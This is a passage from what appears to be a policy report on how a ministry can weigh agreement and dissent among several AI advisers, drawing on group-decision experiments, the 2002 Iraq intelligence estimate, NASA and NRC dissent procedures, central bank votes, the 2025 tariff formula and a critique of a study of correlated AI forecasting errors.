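| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The private channel made juniors feel worse, although it was meant to make them feel safer. Interviews suggest that this was because juniors watched seniors dismiss the ideas they had sent through the AI and could not defend them openly. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors lost nothing when seniors ignored an argument that the AI had produced itself. Juniors who used the channel also had to wait for the AI's turn to speak, by which time the discussion might have moved on.

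Only 12 juniors tried each version, so the averages are rough. The counterargument groups are probably the same 12 groups as in the 2025 study, because the juniors' safety scores match exactly, so the newer study should not count as independent confirmation. If the groups are the same, the first column of the table is misleading, because it averages two sets of juniors who started at different levels. Their safety scores would have risen slightly with counterarguments, from 3.67 to 4.08, and fallen with relayed messages, from about 4.8 to 3.17.

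This study did not measure decision quality either. The juniors who heard counterarguments were happier with the process, even though about 80% of the final decisions matched what the seniors preferred. A ministry should be wary of judging an AI objector by staff surveys, because people may feel that the group has considered their view when their view had little effect on the decision.

### Help with pooling information

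*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result for AI help in a human group. In its hidden-profile task, 414 people in 138 groups of three discussed which of three academics to hire. Everyone knew four of each candidate's ten attributes, and each member privately knew two more. The right choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings.

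Some groups had no help. In others, GPT-5 followed the conversation and could summarise it, encourage a quiet member to speak, or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too early. It sent messages either to the whole group or privately to individual members. GPT-5 did not know the candidates' ratings, so it could not give the group the answer.

| Condition | Groups in which all three chose the right candidate |
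|---|---|
| No help | 15 of 46 (32.6%) |
| Private messages | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |

This is a large improvement, though its exact size is uncertain, with 95% intervals of about 21% to 47% without help and 42% to 70% with it. Participants liked the shared assistant better than the private one, but their ratings of how well the discussion went did not differ between conditions. The study did not measure psychological safety for people in the minority.

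The experiment cannot show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because nearly everyone received summaries and most people also saw a devil's advocate message. Summaries alone might have produced most of the effect. Córdova and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which AI facilitation led groups to share more information but did not reliably make them more accurate.

Part of the gain may come from how the study counted success. A group succeeded only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with AI help were much more likely to vote unanimously. In some of these groups, two members may already have had the right answer and persuaded the third. The same push towards agreement could also make a wrong majority unanimous.

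The task was also easier than the ministry's because each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so one of the three began with a reason to favour the right one. In the 2006 experiment, groups that included such a person did best. If everyone at the ministry has read the same five AI answers, they may all start with the same wrong preference.

Even with messages to the whole group, members shared an average of only 2.3 of the six private facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 without help. A form that asks each official to list what they know before the meeting might well draw out more, at almost no cost.

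*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) describes an experiment in which 45 design students, each working alone, were asked to improve a website where residents report problems such as potholes. One group reviewed their first designs, a second followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people affected, and a third received objections from an AI that had instructions based on the same steps. Both the written steps and the AI led to more reconsideration and more improvements than a plain review. The AI raised more conflicting perspectives, and students who used it came up with more ideas and discarded more. The researchers counted changes and asked students for their own assessments, so the results do not show which designs would have worked best for residents.

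### How people read several advisers

The dissent described so far came from an objector in a discussion, but more often an official will read several answers side by side and have to decide how much weight to give their agreement. People often give it too much because of *correlation neglect*, the habit of counting repeated information as if it were new.

Enke and Zimmermann demonstrated correlation neglect in a 2019 study. Participants estimated an unknown number from several reports, some of which partly repeated the same underlying figure. They knew how the reports had been produced and had enough information to correct for the repetition. Many still treated the reports as independent, while others corrected for the repetition fully.

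The same thing could happen with the ministry's AI systems. Suppose four equally good studies estimate how many newborn deaths the closures would prevent each year. The estimate is 12 in the first study and 4 in each of the other three, so the average of all four is 6. System A reports the first study alone. Systems B, C and D each average the first study with one of the others, so each reports 8. An official who averages the four reports (12, 8, 8 and 8) gets 9, which is 50% too high. The first study has a weight of 5/8 in that average instead of 1/4, because it affected every report.

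An official who knows how the reports overlap can correct the error. The figure from System B's second study must be 4, because 2 × 8 − 12 = 4. In Enke and Zimmermann's experiments, directing people's attention to the separate underlying figures helped a great deal, which suggests that the arithmetic is not the main obstacle. The ministry could ask each system to list the studies behind its estimate, then count studies instead of systems. This would not reveal errors that the systems share from training.

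People can also give too much weight to disagreement. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI that was right on 15 of 20 reviews. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, some also saw a second opinion from another person. They followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly, though they took longer and felt more confident in their correct answers.

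This is partly because the most contrary advisers disagreed with the AI on about 14 of the 20 reviews, when the AI was wrong on only five. At least nine of those disagreements therefore challenged a correct answer. An adviser who usually agreed with the AI could in principle have disagreed only where it was wrong. A second adviser therefore has to be accurate as well as different. Turkmen and colleagues reached the same conclusion about choosing models for a panel.

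In a second experiment with 516 people, Lu and colleagues presented some of the second opinions as coming from another AI. The results were much the same, so people seemed to respond to the opinion itself rather than its source. The Korean seniors, by contrast, said they gave the AI's arguments less weight. Perhaps the source matters more in a discussion where people have positions to defend than in a quick judgment about a film review.

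In a third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could choose whether to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed the AI's mistakes less often without rejecting more of its correct answers, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. People who choose to ask may be more careful to begin with, although the researchers compared them with similar people who had no second opinion. For routine questions, letting officials consult a second system when they have doubts may work better than showing them five answers every time, but an official who is confidently wrong will not ask for one.

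None of these experiments told people how often their advisers made the same mistakes. A ministry could test whether this information helps by telling half its officials that all five systems agree, and telling the other half also that such unanimous answers were wrong about one time in 20 in its own audit. The figure would be useful if it led officials to catch more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

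### When surviving criticism means something

Structured dissent is most likely to improve a decision when people know different facts, have not yet committed to a position and have time to answer the objection. A devil's advocate will mostly add work if the minister has already announced the closures, or if the advocate can only raise doubts that would apply to any plan, such as whether more data might be needed.

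A weak objector can also do harm by making a bad recommendation look well tested. Suppose that the ministry's AI panel gives a wrong recommendation one time in ten, and that an AI objector with similar training finds the flaw in only 20% of those cases. For simplicity, assume that it never defeats a correct recommendation. The chance that a recommendation is still wrong after surviving the objector's criticism is

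(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) = 8.2%.

The review has reduced the risk only from 10% to 8.2%, but the minister may now feel much more confident. If a hospital statistician with separate records would find 80% of the flaws, the remaining risk would be about 2.2%. How much it means for advice to survive criticism therefore depends on how good the critic is at finding the errors this panel makes.

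The ministry can estimate this by planting errors in draft recommendations, such as a wrong travel time or an outdated death rate, and counting how many the objector finds. The planted errors should include mistakes that all five systems made in the audit, because an AI objector is most likely to miss those too.

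## How institutions keep minority positions on record

Ministers can use a sound objection only if they see it. Intelligence agencies, engineers, regulators and central banks have recorded disagreements among their human advisers for decades. Their records show several ways an adviser's objection can fail to reach the person making the decision.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies completed *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a National Intelligence Estimate, which is their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most believed it was also rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Much of the nuclear case depended on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges to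 enrich uranium.

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were probably for artillery rockets. It pointed to the very large quantities, the way Iraq tested the tubes and how little Iraq did to hide the purchases. It also found no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes included this dissent and three others, but some of the four were much easier to find than the rest.

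| Dissent | Place in the estimate |
|---|---|
| INR: no compelling case for a full nuclear programme, and the tubes are probably for rockets | Its own passage at the end of the key judgments, with a pointer in the first paragraph |
| Energy Department: Iraq is rebuilding its programme, but the tubes are probably not part of it | One sentence in brackets |
| Air Force: Iraq's new drones are mainly for reconnaissance, not for spreading chemical or biological agents | One bullet point |
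| INR: claims that Iraq sought uranium in Africa are "highly dubious" | Last sentence of a passage about aluminium tubes, on page 84 |

The dissent on page 84 did not reach President George W. Bush. In January 2003, he told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa. That July, a reporter asked a senior administration official how Bush and his national security adviser could have been unaware of the doubts. "They did not read footnotes in a 90-page document," the official replied, adding that policymakers go by the majority opinion, according to the White House transcript, *Senior Administration Official Holds Background Briefing on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003).

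Mother Jones reports that a summary written for Bush told him that the State and Energy departments thought the tubes were more likely for conventional weapons. He still cited the tubes in the same speech, so displaying a dissent prominently can get it read without getting it accepted.

Congress voted on the war ten days after the agencies issued the estimate. The Hill later asked senators whether they had read all of it before voting (*Few senators read Iraq NIE report*). Twenty-two said they had, while the offices of 38 said they had not or could not recall. A former senior staff member put the true number below ten, and the intelligence committee had no record of who had read it. Those who did read it drew opposite conclusions. Patrick Leahy found enough in it to vote against the war, while Pat Roberts concluded from it that Iraq had the weapons.

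The public had even less information. The Carnegie Endowment's (2004) comparison of the two texts found that the unclassified version left out the dissents of INR, the Energy Department and the Air Force. Where agencies disagreed, the public text attributed the judgment to "most analysts", which hid the dissenters' expertise as well as their number. On the tubes, the minority included the Energy Department's technical experts, whose judgment INR had adopted. The agencies had also removed an admission that they had little specific information on Iraq's chemical stockpile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

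### What the inquiries found

The presidential WMD Commission concluded in its *Case Study* that the estimate's main judgments "were all wrong". The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts set this aside by asking only whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge. They also dismissed Iraq's own explanation as a cover story, which left almost no evidence that could count against their theory.

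*Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that a Senate committee likewise found that the intelligence pointed to rockets. The committee also criticised the CIA for sometimes paying too little attention to other agencies' dissents. Some later reports omitted INR's objection about African uranium, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's weapons declaration in December 2002. When a later document repeats a disputed claim, it therefore needs to include the dissent.

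Better placement of the dissents might not have changed the decision. Kerr notes that it is unclear how much the estimate influenced the administration, since the vice president had already made similar claims in public and Congress, not the administration, had requested it. The dissenters were also only partly right. INR believed that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear weapons capabilities, but postwar investigators found no attempt to rebuild the programme after 1991.

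The most serious limit of a minority record is that it can't preserve an objection nobody raised. The key judgments record no agency that doubted Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and other major intelligence services also believed it did. This was a common failure of the kind that β measures.

The WMD Commission also criticised the president's short daily briefings. Their headlines expressed no doubt, and repeated reports on one topic seemed to confirm each other even when they all came from the same source. Five AI summaries of one hospital review could give the same false impression.

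### A legal duty to consider alternatives

The US *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* required the new Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for *alternative analysis*, also called red-team analysis, in which analysts challenge the information and conclusions in a report. The duty applies only "as appropriate", so the agencies decide which reports need a challenge. The act also requires regular reviews of finished reports by someone who took no part in writing them, and an official to whom analysts can bring complaints of bias. A later amendment added an annual survey of staff on how objective the agencies' analysis is.

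The law on intelligence estimates also became firmer. An older version, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, called for other agencies' views "whenever the Council considers appropriate". The current version, in the US Code's *National Intelligence Council*, includes alternative views among the contents of an estimate without that condition.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts to identify plausible alternative explanations, state the assumptions on which a judgment depends and explain what follows if those assumptions are wrong. Analysts should also name *indicators*, which are events that would change the judgment if observed. Naming indicators would have been useful in 2002, when analysts counted even Iraq's denials as support for their theory.

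The directive also requires analysts to bring significant differences between agencies to the attention of the report's readers, but it doesn't specify where in the report these should appear. Reporting a difference in a last sentence on page 84 would be hard to defend under this rule, though a bullet point might be acceptable.

The same 2004 act offers a model closer to what a ministry needs. It created a board to review how counter-terrorism measures affect privacy and civil liberties. As amended, the act requires the board's reports to include members' minority views and to list every proposal the government carried out against the board's advice. The reports must be unclassified as far as possible, with a classified annex where necessary. A reader can therefore find the overruled advice without searching the whole file.

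### Dissent procedures at NASA

NASA has a standing procedure for objections because its engineers make decisions continuously. It called such an objection a "dissenting opinion" until August 2020, when it changed the term to "formal dissent", according to its governance directive, *NPD 1000.0C* (2023). NASA's presentation *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement that the objector considers important enough for higher management to review promptly.

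The procedure has four main steps:

1. A team member tells the person making the decision about the concern. NASA treats this as a duty.
2. The team member then chooses one of three positions, which NASA's slides on the *Dissenting Opinion Process* set out: agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and dissent.
3. Someone who dissents asks for the objection to go on record and to the next level of management. Technical authorities, who are responsible for engineering, safety or health, guide it through the process.
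4. If the next level does not settle the matter, the dissent can go higher, as far as NASA's administrator.

The middle position in step 2 keeps the system usable because it lets people disagree without starting a review, so managers can take a formal dissent seriously. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* tell staff that such a dissent "is a big deal".

NASA's policy forbids retribution, but staff may not trust it. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former staff addressed a formal dissent to the interim administrator over cuts and other changes at the agency. They warned of a climate of fear that silences employees, according to the magazine Flying. They said they wrote directly to the administrator because their concerns covered the whole agency and earlier complaints had not relieved the pressure to carry out harmful measures. A procedure designed for disputes over a valve or launch date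 may not work well for a dispute over the organisation's direction.

### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) separates objections by timing. Staff can refuse to concur with a draft, or file a *differing professional opinion* against a position that the agency has already adopted. NRC guidance opens the second route to contractors as well as employees. The file of one case, *DPO-2006-004* (2010), shows how the process works:

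| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 May 2006 | Objector submits a 13-page opinion |
| 12 June 2006 | Memo assigns the case |
| 7 July 2006 | Memo sets up a review panel |
| 18 October 2006 | Panel reports |
| 18 December 2006 | Manager decides |
| 18 January 2007 | Objector appeals |
| 31 January 2007 | Request for the office director's views on the contested issues |
| 20 May 2010 | NRC releases the file to the public |

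An ad hoc review panel is small and temporary, and it reports to a senior manager, who makes the decision. Leeds appointed three people to the panel for a 2008 case about a generic safety issue at reactors (*Ad Hoc Review Panel*, 2008).

The 2006 objector waited more than six months for a first decision, and some disputes can't wait that long. After an emergency generator exploded at the Palo Verde nuclear plant, the owner asked to run the reactor for up to 62 days with only one such generator. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes the differing opinions that staff filed when the NRC agreed. At the pace of the 2006 case, a decision on them would have come months after the 62 days ended. In July 2023, the NRC approved a revised directive that introduced a rapid process and new time limits (NRC, 2023).

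Few people use the procedure. The NRC (2014) counted 28 opinions since 2004, or two to three a year. Staff withdrew one and managers decided 24. In a staff survey, 15% said they would be unwilling to file one. The NRC found this encouraging, but it is easier to say in a survey that you would object than to do it, and the 15% may include people who have something to object to. The count of decisions doesn't show how many objectors won, or whether those who won were right.

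The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once asked a special panel to review past dissenting opinions and identify staff whose objections had contributed to safety without adequate recognition. A ministry could review overruled AI advice in the same way to learn which kinds of objection deserve more attention. The NRC has revised its process for handling dissent over decades, but the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) still listed it among the things the NRC should improve.

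### Votes at a central bank

Central banks offer something that the other institutions lack, a long series of dissents in numbers. The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee each vote on the interest rate, and the Bank publishes every member's vote. Petra Gerlach-Kristen (2004), in *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?*, used a simple measure of disagreement:

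skew = average rate that members voted for − rate that the committee set.

Suppose six members of a rate-setting committee vote to keep the rate at 4% and three vote for 3.75%. The average vote is about 3.92%, so the skew, which is the average vote minus the chosen rate, is about −0.08 percentage points. Gerlach-Kristen found that the skew helped to predict the next changes in the rate, even after allowing for what financial markets already expected. A later cut was more likely when a minority had voted for a lower rate.

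Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal (2012), in *Central Banks' Voting Records and Future Policy*, found that votes helped predict future policy in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In their model, votes predict policy only if members vote independently enough of one another. That is another reason to record AI systems' answers before any discussion.

Predicting what a committee will do is easier than being right about the economy. The dissenters vote again at the next meeting and may persuade colleagues, and a member who always wants lower rates will seem to have foreseen every cut. The comparison with AI is also imperfect because committee members serve for years, while developers replace their models every few months. If an AI panel's vote on closures moves from 5–0 to 3–2 within a year, the cause may be a software update rather than new evidence about maternity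 care.

### Thin evidence on better decisions

None of these records shows that writing down dissent improved decisions. Research on *structured analytic techniques*, step-by-step methods that intelligence agencies use to test assumptions and compare explanations, comes closer to the question. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (RAND, 2016), Artner, Girven and Bruce found that the agencies did not systematically evaluate whether the techniques worked. In their pilot study, reports that used the techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes and implications, but they did not test whether those reports were more accurate.

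A later experiment did test accuracy. In the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, an analyst lists the possible explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned this method with colleagues who used no particular method. The trained analysts were slightly less accurate. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%.

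One experiment on one kind of task isn't conclusive, and the laboratory work on devil's advocates was more favourable to structured disagreement. Still, the ministry has more reason to expect a minority record to widen the range of options than to make the final choice more accurate. A record also makes later review possible. In 2004, investigators could say which agencies had doubted the tubes, and why, because the estimate had preserved their reasons.

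### What to record about an AI panel

A human dissenter can answer questions, appeal and raise the matter again when new facts appear, but an AI system does none of this unless someone asks it to. The developer may also have withdrawn the version that objected by the time anyone reviews the record. The record therefore has to be complete enough to understand without consulting the system, and a named official has to be responsible for it.

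Here is an invented entry for the maternity decision:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact question | "Should the ministry close maternity units with fewer than 400 births a year? Give a recommendation, reasons and sources." |
| Systems and conditions | Systems A to E, asked on 12 January 2027 in fresh sessions with web search on. Full version names, settings and retrieved pages are in the file. |
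| Answers before discussion | A, B, C and D: close all the units. E: close all except Upper Valley. |
| Repeat runs | E exempted Upper Valley in 9 of 10 fresh sessions. The other four did so in 2 of 40. |
| Reason and evidence | The valley road is shut for about six weeks each winter, and the detour takes 110 minutes. An official confirmed both figures with the roads authority. |
| After discussion | E switched to closing all the units. No system had disputed the road closure. |
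| Who set the view aside, and why | Head of maternity policy, 20 January 2027. The ambulance service has promised helicopter cover while the road is shut. |
| What would show it right | The helicopter is unavailable on more than three days of a road closure, or over a quarter of women in labour take more than 90 minutes to reach hospital during one. |
| Review | 1 May 2028, by an auditor who did not work on the decision. |
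| Place in the briefing | First page, second paragraph. |

The exact question belongs in the record because a reviewer may want to reword it and ask again. The answers from before the discussion show that system E objected. If the official had saved only the final round, the file would show five systems in favour of closure.

The entry also gives the official's reason for overruling system E, so a reader can tell a bad decision from a reasonable one that turned out badly. If the ambulance service later cancels the helicopter, the ministry knows which decision to reopen and need not wait for the review.

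If Upper Valley has 150 births a year, only about 17 fall within a six-week road closure. Newborn deaths are far too rare among so few births to show whether system E was right. Travel times and helicopter availability are better indicators because they will show this sooner, though even they may need more than one winter.

Commercial products such as Microsoft's Model Council can save part of this record automatically, but no vendor can supply the ministry's reason for rejecting an answer or the facts that would make it reconsider.

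### Dissent that is only noise

Human dissenters seldom change their minds between morning and afternoon for no reason, but AI systems can. Suppose that each of five systems recommends keeping a unit open in 10% of runs, purely by chance. If the official asks each system once, the probability that at least one dissents is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

The ministry would then record a "minority position" on two questions in five, and it would often disappear when the question was asked again. Asking each question ten times distinguishes chance dissent from a stable position fairly well. A system that dissents by chance in 10% of runs would dissent in at least five runs out of ten only about once in 600 sets of ten, so dissent in nine out of ten, as in the example, is clearly a stable position.

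Even an unstable position may contain a useful fact. If a system mentions the winter road closure in only one run, the official should still check it, because the number of mentions doesn't determine whether the closure is real. Repetition is a good test of a recommendation, but officials should not discard a checkable claim just because it appears only once.

### Records that nobody reads

At the rates in the Minority Sentinel study, a ministry that put 500 questions a year to its panel would collect 195 dissents, of which about 50 would be correct. A minister is unlikely to read them all, but a summary that said only "most systems agree" would repeat the mistake made in the public version of the Iraq estimate.

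Officials could sort dissenting AI answers in a way modelled on NASA's three positions. If an answer differs in emphasis but supports the same decision, it can stay in a searchable file. If its objection would change the decision or the number of people harmed, the first page of the briefing should state that objection in two or three sentences, with its strongest checkable fact. Someone who did not write the recommendation should do the sorting, since the official who favours closure has a reason to find every objection minor. The minister's office could also confirm for the record which dissents the minister has seen; the Senate had no such record in 2002.

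### Who may see the record

Publication would let hospitals, patients and journalists check whether the ministry overlooked something. But prompts can contain patients' details or confidential advice, and officials who expect every exchange to be made public may stop asking questions that could produce awkward answers. They may also consult a chatbot privately and record nothing. The privacy board's arrangement, a public report with a restricted annex, would suit many of these cases. The public part should state that there was a dissent, the main reason for it and the review date, even if the supporting documents stay closed.

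Confidentiality also affects the officials who handle the record, because putting an AI system's objection in front of a minister could endanger their careers, even though the system has no career to lose. A ministry could reduce this risk by requiring officials to record any stable dissent that would change the decision, so that including it is routine and any omission has to be explained.

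## AI advice in government and forecasting as observed

The best-known case outside experiments of several AI systems giving the same policy advice involves a trade formula that the US government used in April 2025. Nobody has shown that the government consulted any of these systems.

### The tariff formula

On 2 April 2025, President Donald Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on imports from around the world. The word suggested that each rate matched a country's barriers to American goods. Within hours, the journalist James Surowiecki had reproduced the rates with a much simpler calculation, dividing the US trade deficit with a country by that country's exports to the US and halving the result. *Trump's tariff numbers appear to have been calculated* (Confino, 2025) works through the European Union's rate. A deficit of $235.6 billion divided by exports of $605.8 billion is about 39%, half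 of which rounds to 20%. Countries for which the calculation gave less than 10% got a rate of 10%.

A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, objected that "we literally calculated tariff and non tariff barriers" and shared the official formula, as Roberts (2025), in *Trump's tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why*, recounts. USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative, explains the reasoning behind it. Written out, the formula is

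tariff rate = (imports − exports) / (ε × φ × imports).

Here φ is the share of a tariff that passes into import prices, and ε is how strongly imports fall when prices rise. A tariff then reduces imports by tariff rate × φ × ε × imports, and the formula sets this reduction equal to the deficit. USTR set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is 1, so the tariff rate equals the deficit divided by imports, which is Surowiecki's calculation before the halving. The formula includes no foreign tariffs or regulations. USTR argued that measuring thousands of separate barriers was "complex, if not impossible", so it used the deficit as a proxy for all of them. The White House was therefore disputing what the calculation meant, not the arithmetic.

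Users of the social network X soon noticed that chatbots suggest much the same method. Dawn's *Trump's new tariff math looks a lot like ChatGPT's* (2025) describes a test by the technology site The Verge, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for "an easy way" to calculate tariffs that would balance US trade with each partner, "with the goal of driving bilateral trade deficits to zero". All four proposed a version of the deficit-based formula, and Grok and Claude also suggested halving the result. They disagreed about whether to add a 10% minimum on top.

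All four systems also mentioned drawbacks, some more seriously than others, and Gemini gave a page of reasons the plan could backfire. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) reports that ChatGPT gave the same formula with a warning about inefficiency, foreign retaliation and harm to the US economy. An official who reported only that four systems agreed on the formula would have left out their warnings, which were the most useful part of the advice.

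### What the shared answer shows

The Verge took two phrases in its question almost word for word from the government. USTR's document describes a tariff "necessary to balance bilateral trade deficits" and refers to "driving bilateral trade deficits to zero". The question therefore supplied the goal, and the word "easy" discouraged anything more complicated than a division. Four economists working independently might well have written the same formula.

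This makes the episode weak evidence of correlated error, because the formula is a fair answer to the question asked. The problem is the question's premise that trade with every country ought to balance. Fortune's *Trump's tariff formula was rigged to get inflated rates* (2025) quotes the economists Corinth and Veuger, who note that a deficit also depends on capital flows, supply chains, geography and what each country is good at producing. The maternity ministry could make the same mistake by asking, "What is an easy way to choose which units to close so that every unit costs the same per birth?" Five systems would probably agree on a cut-off, but their agreement would not show whether equal cost is a sensible aim.

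A better test would have asked how a government should respond to foreign trade barriers, without mentioning deficits or asking for an easy method. If all four chatbots had still proposed the formula, that would have been much more worrying. The Verge also ran its test after Surowiecki had published the formula, so a chatbot that searched the web might have found it.

Comparing chatbots would also have missed a separate mistake. Corinth and Veuger of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said the formula used the wrong value for φ. USTR defines φ as the effect of tariffs on *import* prices but justifies its figure of 0.25 with evidence about *retail* prices. If tariffs passed fully into import prices, φ would be 1 and the EU's rate before halving would be about 10% instead of 39%. The chatbots' simple version contains no φ, so agreement among them could not confirm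 or challenge its value. An official could have found the problem by reading the study that USTR cites.

### Where the formula came from

Two days after the announcement, Roberts said AI was the best guess for the formula's origin. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch goes further in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, writing that the administration seems to have applied the chatbots' answers, though it concedes that this can't be proven.

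According to The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump's whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025), aides from several agencies spent weeks preparing more sophisticated options, and Trump personally chose the simple formula. The newspaper could not establish who had proposed it, but noted that it resembled a method that Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, had published during the first Trump administration. Navarro's work would explain the formula without any AI, and it might also explain the chatbots' answers if it was in their training text.

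Officials have not clearly explained where the tariff formula came from. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, credited government economists at the Council of Economic Advisers and USTR. AEI's *Trump's tariff formula is still wrong* reports that the council's chairman deflected responsibility and said the president had chosen the formula. When a senator asked the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, whether his office had helped develop it, he replied in the U.S. Senate's *Questions for the Record* (2025) that the process was "deliberative" and that USTR had published a description on behalf of the White House.

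No public evidence shows that AI produced the formula. A policy's resemblance to a chatbot's answer can't show where the policy came from, because one may come from the other, both may draw on the same published work, or both may follow from the same simple arithmetic. A dated record of who proposed each option would have quickly settled the question.

### Three forecasters that look like one

Forecasts are easier to study than tariffs because they can eventually be checked against what happened. Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* uses 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, that resolved between 2019 and 2025. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every event. Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% has an error of −0.3 if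 the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't.

The correlation between the models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. Some models may have memorised outcomes from their training text, so Spiro also removed 154 questions that all three had answered confidently and correctly. The average was then 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect a single noisy oracle, equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters.

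This conclusion doesn't follow, because every model's error contains the same outcome. Suppose two people know nothing about the events and each picks a random number between 20% and 80% for every question. Half of the events happen. When one does, both people's errors are negative, and when one doesn't, both are positive. Their errors rise and fall together although their forecasts have nothing in common. For unrelated forecasts like these,

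error correlation = outcome variance / (outcome variance + forecast variance).

By Spiro's measure, two people guessing at random between 20% and 80% would have a correlation of 0.89, higher than that between GPT-4o and Claude. An outcome that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.25, and a random guess in that range has a variance of 0.03, so the correlation is 0.25 / 0.28.

The models may still have a great deal in common. Their forecasts were better than random, which lowers the correlation that the outcomes alone would create, and the share of events that happened may not have been half. Neither 0.89 nor 0 is therefore the right baseline for these data, and the figure of 0.77 doesn't measure how much the models have in common. Kohli's correlation of 0.39 avoids this particular flaw because it records only whether an answer was wrong, not in which direction. Two people who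 answered yes or no by tossing a coin would have a correlation of zero on that measure.

Spiro could use the existing data to correct the problem by calculating the correlation twice, once for events that happened and once for events that didn't. The outcome is the same for every event within each group, so it can't make the errors correlate. Any remaining correlation would come from the forecasts themselves, though some of it would still reflect evidence that any sensible forecaster would use.

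The paper's figures on average bias are more useful to an official. All three models overestimated how likely events were, GPT-4o by 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. Averaging the three leaves a bias of 11 points, since errors in the same direction don't cancel. If the ministry asked these models whether a new helicopter service would start on time, it should have expected all three to overestimate the chance. These models date from about 2024, and newer ones may have a different bias or none.

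### Whether people absorbed the models' bias

Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had begun to copy AI. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, and 179 of the Metaculus questions were open both before and after that date. For each, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023.

The community tended to move towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20, but people and models could both have been moving towards the truth as news came in. After Spiro allowed for the eventual outcome, the community moved only an extra 0.23 points towards the models for every 10 points between the models' forecast and the community's earlier one. The 95% interval runs from 0.27 points away from the models to 0.73 points towards them, so the data are consistent with either no influence or a modest one.

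If people really had moved by the estimated amount, a study of this size would have had only about a 23% chance of detecting it (its statistical power). Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but on the paper's own figures, 500 would raise the power only to about 46%. Reaching the usual target of 80% would take roughly 1,300 questions.

Timing is a bigger problem than sample size. The second forecast often came only two or three months after ChatGPT's launch, but Spiro measured influence using forecasts from models released in 2024, which nobody could have consulted in February 2023. The result is therefore very weak evidence about whether people absorb AI forecasts today.

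Metaculus users are also unusual. Their community forecast had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three models, partly because they had access to news that the models lacked. Still, people with such a record have little reason to defer to a chatbot, and less than an official with an evening deadline and no forecasting experience.

In a third analysis, Spiro compared the subjects on which people and models were too optimistic. Before ChatGPT, their patterns of over-optimism across five subjects had a correlation of 0.87, and both overestimated technology most. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. Spiro takes the earlier correlation as a sign that models learned human biases from their training text. That is plausible, but five subjects are very few, and chance could easily have produced the change.

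The shared outcomes are a problem here too. If fewer new technologies arrived than anyone expected, both people and models would appear biased about technology. The paper also compares both periods with a single set of model biases. If that set comes from all the questions, about three-quarters of which belong to the earlier period, the models shared far more outcomes with people in that period. That alone could make the earlier resemblance stronger.

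### How officials use AI for advice

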